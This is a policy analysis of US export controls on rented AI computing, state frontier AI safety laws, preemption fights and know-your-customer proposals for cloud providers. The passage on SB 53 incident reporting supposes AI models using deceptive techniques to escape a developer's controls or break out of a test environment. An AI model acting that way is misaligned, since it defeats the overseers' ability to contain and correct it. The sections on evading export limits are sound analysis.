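The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it tried to stop Chinese companies from buying them through other countries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a license to send the chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applied if the entity's ultimate parent was based there.

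A Chinese company therefore couldn't have Nvidia's best chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore. But a Malaysian firm could buy them, install them in Malaysia and rent them to that subsidiary, because under the 2009 advice the rental was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but renting gave Chinese companies a way to use them that looked lawful.

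Renting AI chips is nearly as useful to a developer as owning them, because when training ends, the developer can download the finished model and run it on whatever chips it has in its home country.

### The Diffusion Rule and its unfinished replacement

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send AI chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the main exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories would have been able to receive chips without a license. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved licenses up to a national cap, and large cloud companies could have obtained a single authorization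 to build data centers in many places.

The rule also restricted exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. This would probably have made renting chips less attractive to Chinese developers, because a model trained abroad is of limited use to a company that can't take the weights home.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. During the 18 months before the replacement, BIS warned that cloud providers might need a license if they knew that a customer from an embargoed country would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It remained unclear whether training for ordinary commercial purposes required one.

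In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chip sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which BIS had normally refused. One condition was that the Chinese buyer have know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS had clear authority to require this because the seller already needed a license, and BIS can attach conditions to licenses.

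The Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies into a different section of the regulations, as *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Some companies wondered whether they still had to follow that part if BIS wasn't enforcing the rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that they did. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement had applied since November 17, 2023, including to subsidiaries outside China. The clarification did not settle who could rent the chips.

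### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could control a foreigner's use of an American chip over a network, as it controls the export of the chip itself. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it went no further. In January 2026 the House passed the bill again, by 369 votes to 22. BIS supported the bill.

The bill had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to start again in the next Congress.

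### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued its new rule without waiting for the Senate to act. Its press release is dated November 15, 2026, though most law firms date the release of the text to November 16. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. Because it is an interim final rule, it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains.

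The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It also tightens the rules for foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs. Its main new provision, section 744.24, deals with rented computing.

Under this section, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows the center provides or will provide covered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country on BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part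 of China.

The license requirement still applies after the first sale. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS considers this a transfer within Thailand, so the operator needs a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centers.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers indirect access, where a customer from elsewhere trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. The first case is fairly clear. If a French developer rents chips in Norway to train a model for a Chinese client, the client is in effect using the data center through the developer. The last case is much broader. If a French developer sells the same chatbot to thousands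 of businesses and one of them is Chinese, it is unclear how much of the developer's computing would count toward the limit.

### Why the threshold is about 750 H100 chips

The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance, or TPP, is BIS's measure of a chip's power. It equals twice the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip's advertised speed already counts each of these steps as two operations, so the calculation reduces to

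TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. This avoids much of the ambiguity over number formats in BIS's 2024 proposal on computing clusters. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758 chips. National Law Review made the same calculation for several other chips.

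| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is low, at less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import per year without a license. It equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 FLOP/s that would have made an American cluster reportable. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 116 days to perform 3 × 10^24, roughly the number used to train DeepSeek's V3. A Chinese developer could therefore stay just below the limit and still train a model that was among the world's best two years ago.

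WilmerHale reads the limit as applying to the total computing power a data center provides to all covered companies. Ten Chinese startups renting 80 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, though none of them would come close alone. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are linked only digitally.

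A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators would seem to stay below the limit at both. If it used the chips together to train one model, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked, but the operators might not know about each other. Splitting chips this way works only on a small scale. A developer that wanted 30,000 H100s would need about 40 separate data centers, and using only two would put each at almost 20 times the limit.

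### What a chip seller has to know about its customer's customers

The license requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, which, as in the 2024 cloud proposal, includes awareness of a high probability. BIS goes further here by requiring a seller, to show that it lacked knowledge, to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

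These checks have to cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in an embargoed country or Macau. This is wider than the test for a covered company, which depends only on where the company is headquartered. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through spinoffs and reorganizations. But a fund in Hong Kong may own a small share of an Indian startup that is not a Chinese company. The data center would have to discover that stake and decide whether it mattered.

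When a chip sale needs no license, the seller generally has to warn the buyer that later renting the chips to covered companies could require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the buyer, not the original seller, would have to apply for that license.

The result resembles the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, except that chip sellers enforce the checks, which take place at foreign data centers. Sellers have considerable leverage because a data center that refuses to answer may not get its next chips. But they have less reason than a government to be suspicious, since they profit from every sale. A seller that receives a plausible list of customers will probably accept it, especially if there are several resellers between the data center and the company that uses the chips.

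### Data centers that already serve Chinese customers

A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could leave an operator without permission.

BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it reasonably means more than 12,000,000 TPP, like the limit for new shipments. BIS will consider applications case by case, so officials can approve some arrangements and refuse others that look similar to outsiders.

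An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS could put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need a license to receive controlled American goods. A data center that can't buy new American chips would lose much of its business within a few years. The threat is much weaker for an operator with no plans to expand.

### The exception for recommendations

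No license is needed if covered companies use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users, such as shoes in an online store or the next video on social media. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The seller must still report the arrangement to BIS.

The tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and a tool that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A Chinese video company could therefore rent a large cluster abroad to recommend videos to users, but not to generate videos.

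This exception will be hard to police because a data center has to rely on the customer's description of its work. Chip readings that reveal training wouldn't prove misuse, since recommendation models need training too. A customer with a legitimate recommendation system could use spare hours on the same cluster to train a chatbot. The customer's bills would look much the same, and the seller's report to BIS would describe only the declared use.

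### Five countries that need licenses

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says the risk of buyers diverting the chips is higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

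Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips into its Malaysian data centers without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Section 744.24 still applies to the American company if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies.

The five-country requirement is easier to enforce than the limits on renting because customs officials and BIS can see where a shipment is going, but they can't easily see who logs in to a machine afterward. The requirement also applies to companies with no Chinese customers, and how much it delays them will depend on how quickly BIS handles their applications.

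### Whether BIS already had the power

BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, then acted without the bill. It calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American law already barred covered companies from buying the chips anywhere without a license. A Chinese company that rents the chips gets the same computing power, so on this view BIS is only applying the same policy to rentals.

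That argument is good for new shipments. Sending a chip from California to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has long required licenses for exports when the sender knows that someone will use the product for a forbidden purpose. A court would have little reason to treat running a data center that serves Chinese developers differently from other forbidden uses. BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked this power, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm authority they think they have.

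BIS has a weaker legal case for controlling chips that are already abroad. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and it argues that a data center makes such a change when it starts serving covered companies. But a cloud company's users change every hour, and under the 2009 advice BIS did not treat serving a new user as an activity it controlled. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide.

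The 90-day deadline is even harder to justify. A data center that bought its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 hasn't moved the chips or changed how they are used. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS can probably restrict future shipments to such a data center, but it would struggle to punish the operator merely for continuing to serve that customer.

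BIS also claims some of these rentals were illegal all along. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a shipment to a data center if a covered company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power remotely. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

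The claim has some basis, because the 2023 rule concerned shipping chips, while the older advice concerned renting out access to them. A company could therefore ship chips "for" a Chinese firm even if the later rental was not an export. But BIS had told the industry for years that it didn't control computing services, and the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention them. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 shipment could make a strong case that it had no fair warning.

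These questions may take years to reach a judge. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from the statute under which companies normally sue agencies. A challenger would have to bring a constitutional claim, argue that BIS had gone entirely beyond its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest it. If a court reached the question, *Loper Bright* would help the challenger, because the judge would decide independently what counts as a transfer.

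Most companies will probably comply rather than risk the penalties. Under the act, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in controlled American goods. It can demand records from exporters and check on chips abroad, but it keeps few officers overseas and usually needs the host government's cooperation to visit a site.

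### A rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. Agencies often consult one another on export rules, but they seldom say publicly that another part of the government wrote one of their rules. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

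The phrase probably doesn't affect the rule's validity. Commerce has the legal power to issue export controls, BIS issued this one in its own name, and the White House may tell a department what policy to follow. A challenger could argue that Commerce never made the decision itself, but courts are reluctant to examine disputes inside the executive branch.

The division could matter more in practice, because BIS will decide which data centers get licenses, what "significant" means and which violations to pursue. If its leaders opposed the rule, they could approve applications generously without changing its text. The Treasury and the National Security Council would then have to keep pressing BIS to enforce the rule they wrote.

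### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not cover chips that remain in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review points out that a chip installed in an American data center has not been exported. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as aimed at operators of data centers outside the United States.

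Suppose a Chinese developer wants to do the 96-day run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100s. If the cluster were in Malaysia, a seller that knew of the plan would need a license, because the cluster's total of about 475 million TPP is almost 40 times the limit. If the developer rented the same cluster in Virginia, neither the developer nor the cloud company would need a license under this rule. The older advice on computing services would still support their position, and the control on exporting model weights, which might have applied when the developer downloaded them, is gone.

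Other laws would still prohibit some of this business. American companies may not support certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, wherever the computers are, and sanctions forbid most dealings with some countries and companies. A large American cloud company might turn the customer away to avoid a scandal. But if it accepted an ordinary commercial developer as a customer, no federal rule would require it to report the training run. The 2024 cloud proposal would have filled much of this gap.

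The Remote Access Security Act might also have closed the gap. It appears to define remote access by the user's distance from the chip, and does not require the chip to be abroad. Congress could therefore give BIS authority over foreigners' use of a data center in Virginia without treating the rental as an export. The bill would not cover an American developer using the same data center.

### What BIS learns about the models

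BIS will receive monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the date. BIS could use them to estimate, for example, how much computing power American companies are building in Malaysia. The reports don't cover the number of operations in a training run, what a model can do or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

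The customer checks require a data center to find out who owns its customers, and may require a seller to ask whether a French or Indian customer is training models for a Chinese company. Private companies hold this information, and BIS sees it only when it asks. Even then, BIS may learn that a customer trained a model for a Chinese client without learning anything about the model.

Foreign governments may end up better informed than the United States about how data centers use AI chips. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Combined with BIS's shipping records, those figures could reveal missing chips or a cluster with much more activity than its declared customers would explain. The United States requires no comparable disclosure from domestic data centers.

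BIS could learn more by attaching conditions to its export licenses, as it did in January for certain sales to China. It could require a foreign data center to report every covered company's training runs above a given size, or to let inspectors read its power meters. But an American developer that trains on chips in Virginia needs no export license, so BIS cannot impose such conditions on it through licensing.

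## State laws on AI developers, and California's vetoed rule for computing clusters

A state can regulate a company that does business there even if no foreign customer, bank or federal contract is involved. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether their customers were training powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, but these laws put duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them chips.

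### What cluster operators would have had to do

Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) concerned developers of "covered models". At first, this meant mainly models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. One section dealt with anyone who operated a computing cluster, which the bill defined much as President Biden's executive order had, with the same minimum of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed written procedures to:

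- establish who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks before each further use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
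- promptly shut down, if necessary, any machines on which the customer was training or running models.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these "know your customer" requirements. They resembled the checks Commerce had proposed for foreign cloud customers that January, but they would have covered American customers too. They would not have required the operator to find out who owned the customer, so a developer could still have hidden behind a shell company.

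An operator would have had to send the state information only if the attorney general asked for it, and the attorney general would have needed some reason to ask. The federal Stored Communications Act would have complicated such requests, because it limits what cloud companies may disclose to state officials, and California cannot create exceptions to a federal statute. The bill also didn't specify when an operator had to use its ability to shut a customer down. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order after a violation, but could not have issued one.

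The definitions also left gaps. The bill did not specify whether a cluster's speed should be measured with sparsity. Without sparsity, the 30,000 H100s in the running example again fall below the cluster threshold, so the operator would have had no duties even though its customer was training a covered model. The price test would also have excluded more models as chips became cheaper. The run that costs about $138 million at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $97 million at $1.40, and the model would not have been covered.

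An operator would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A cloud company might have risked a $50,000 fine to keep a $138 million customer, although the attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order.

### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that a law based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large system even when it performed basic functions, and ignored whether anyone used it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

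Newsom's veto message mentions companies "providing the computing power" only once, in its description of the bill. He did not object to the customer checks, the records or the shutdown requirement. His criticism of how the bill defined a covered model affects them indirectly, since an operator's duties depended on that definition. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently did not oppose every threshold based on counting operations. That law places no duties on cluster operators, although Newsom had not called for removing them in his veto message.

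### The three laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier developer that has raised billions of dollars from investors but falls below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents, though the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

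The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to add the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so they cannot stay below the threshold by counting the stages separately. BIS's 2024 proposal left open whether developers must combine these stages.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

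New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

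| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
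| Statement of the developer's identity and owners | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duty on a cloud provider as such | None | None | None |

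The source for the Illinois penalties is a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering SB 53, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

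Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California's 15-day deadline is much longer than the 72 hours in the other two states. But the definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, only SB 53 was in force. Public accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries and no damage anywhere near $1 billion. So OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to escape its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that breaking out of a test environment isn't deception, or that its models were doing what a hacking test required. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may not learn how a developer answered such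 questions.

### Who checks what developers report

Only Illinois requires an outsider to check a developer's compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the final text does not. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the draft set that date because more AI auditors were needed.

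Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Amazon and Google therefore could not audit Anthropic, because both invest in it. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on site without copying them or taking notes. Amazon imposed similar terms on the Federal Reserve's examiners in 2019. The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full text. The audit covers the framework and the published reports, so the auditor has no explicit duty to recount the operations in a training run.

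Two other California bills concern who may do such checking. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, and SB 813 provided for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify developers.

New York gives its new office in the Department of Financial Services more room to ask questions. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement lists names, addresses, contacts and the main owners, along with "all the information required by the office". The Illinois act has a similar phrase. Officials in either state might therefore be able to ask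 where a developer trains its models, how many chips it uses and who rents them to it. A developer could object that the legislature listed the information it wanted and did not include training sites.

### Cloud companies under the state laws

These laws impose duties on Google as a developer when it trains Gemini, but not when it rents chips to Anthropic. A cloud company that serves another firm's model to customers might worry about one New York provision, which imposes the daily fine on "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the fine concerns statements "required by this section", and only large frontier developers have to file them.

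The laws will probably affect cloud providers mainly through their contracts with developers. A developer's framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft. If the weights are on rented machines, the developer needs security promises from their owner. The developer can enforce those promises only as a customer, and the state can act only against the developer.

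The states could also use cloud companies to check whether a model is over the threshold. They now depend on developers to count their own operations and report when a model exceeds it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with the aim of letting someone other than the developer verify them. A cloud company's bills are the most obvious evidence, but California would need a new law to make cloud companies disclose them regularly.

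### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from a federal broadband program that isn't needed to build networks. The tasks it gave the FCC and the FTC appear to have led only to a proposed policy statement from the FTC.

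The order does not override any state law, so the task force has to convince a court that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The task force appears not to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

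The order also called for a legislative proposal to override state AI laws. It exempted some laws from the proposal, including those on AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The White House probably meant laws on land, water and electricity, but the exemption could arguably also cover a state rule on who rents a computing cluster.

Congress has not agreed on preemption either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with a three-year ban (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

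They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. That phrase leaves unclear whether existing laws would count as new. On November 19, Trahan outlined a weaker version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

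Both versions of the ban appear to allow a state rule on cloud providers, because the ban concerns obligations on developers. California could argue that a new version of its vetoed cluster rule would place the duty on the company that owns the machines. A developer might answer that requiring that company to question customers about their models effectively regulates the customers.

The industry wants a single national law, arguing that conflicting state requirements are expensive, especially for small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, made this argument at a panel on December 1. The argument has some merit for AI laws in general, but much less for these three. They share their main definitions and concern only companies that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and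 a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the bill's ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI," although he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January. That improves the chances of Trahan's weaker version. If the bill doesn't pass before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the president, who wants states to stop regulating AI, could veto it. If Congress preempts these state laws, SB 53 expressly gives way.

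### A California developer, a Texas cluster and a Washington owner

Suppose a large California developer rents 120,000 H100s in Texas from a company headquartered in Washington State. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

California can apply SB 53 to the developer even though the chips are in Texas, because the act covers developers regardless of where they train their models. But the developer doesn't have to announce the run. The state might first learn of the model when the developer releases it or submits a summary of risks from internal use, which is normally due every three months. If California's attorney general suspected a violation, investigators could subpoena the developer's contracts and invoices to learn how many chips it had rented and for how long. Those records are probably the state's best source on the cluster,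 since SB 53 requires nothing of the cluster's owner. The attorney general could also seek the owner's records as evidence, but if the owner refused, California might need help from a court in Washington or Texas.

Whether the New York and Illinois laws cover a developer depends on its business in those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in practice means every major developer. But New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A new model developed entirely in California and Texas comes under the act only when someone uses or offers it in New York.

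Texas has the strongest claim to inspect the cluster because the machines are on its territory, but it appears to have no law that requires their owner to report who trains models on them. The state's AI act, in force since January 2026, bans systems built for a few harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide, and lets the attorney general demand information from a developer after a complaint. Texas also regulates very large electricity users under a 2025 law with a 75-megawatt threshold. The chips alone can draw 84 megawatts, so officials can ask about the site's power demand and backup generators.

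Washington's courts clearly have jurisdiction over the owner, and the company probably keeps its billing records there. But Washington also appears to have no reporting duty for those courts to enforce.

The harder legal question is whether California could make the owner check its customers by reviving the duty in SB 1047. That bill set no territorial limit, so as written it covered a cluster anywhere, even one in Texas with only Texan customers. The Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate business in other states, but the limits are uncertain. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. That law concerned meat sold in California, but in 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that California could not demand royalties on artworks that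 its residents resold in other states.

A cluster rental falls between the two cases. The owner would argue that it signed the contract in Washington and runs the machines in Texas, and that only its customer's address is in California. California would answer that the developer's engineers control the training run from California and download the finished model there. California would have a reasonable argument for requiring the owner to identify that customer. It would have a weaker one for requiring the owner to be able to shut down machines in Texas, and almost none for asking about Texan customers. A Texas law on clusters in Texas would avoid most of these doubts, but a developer could escape it by renting chips in Oklahoma.

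## Proposals for giving one body the job

California can question a developer about a cluster in Texas, the FTC can order companies to describe past training runs, and BIS can track the chips it licenses for export, but no agency has the whole job of overseeing frontier AI. Since 2023, researchers and members of Congress have proposed ways to give that job to one body. They disagree about which companies should have legal duties and whether the main aim is safety, competition or keeping American computing power from China.

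### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Banks must identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar scheme for providers of AI computing. The threshold for these checks would start at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so only a handful of customers would face them.

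A provider would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, and compare them with government records. It would ask for a general description of the work and, if the customer rented the machines to others, look into who was using them. Afterward it would watch for signs of changes, such as training on machines rented to serve a finished model.

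The government would define what makes a customer high-risk, and the provider would report customers that matched. Possible signs include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting much more computing power than the leading models normally need. Under the computing-power test, a provider in 2023 would probably have reported a run of 10^26 operations, roughly five times the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. Such a run is no longer unusual for a frontier developer, so an American company with known investors could now do one without being reported, although the provider would still have the records if officials asked.

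A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with help from BIS, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It could fine providers and order them to cut off customers that broke the rules. Egan and Heim also want spot checks, and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers, because officials who know less about computing than the providers do could easily miss violations. The banking precedent supports their caution. Regulators barely enforced the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. A $500,000 fine against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports.

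In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including his coauthor on the earlier paper, proposed a larger role for providers. A provider would also help protect models from theft, check what developers had told the government, and enforce the rules developers had to follow. If Congress required developers to have a license, for example, a cloud company would have to refuse service to any developer without one. It might also have to stop a training run that exceeded the amount of computation officials had approved.

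A central authority in Commerce would again need to supervise the providers. The paper suggests licensing them and keeping a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which could reveal a large undeclared cluster.

The two papers differ on how much of this would require Congress to act. Egan and Heim thought the president could begin under the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, and issue a new order if he needed authority over developers' own data centers. That was too optimistic, because an executive order can't supply a power that Congress has not granted, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest. The 2024 paper acknowledges that limit and says the scheme will probably need new legislation.

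### Where the gatekeeper scheme could fail

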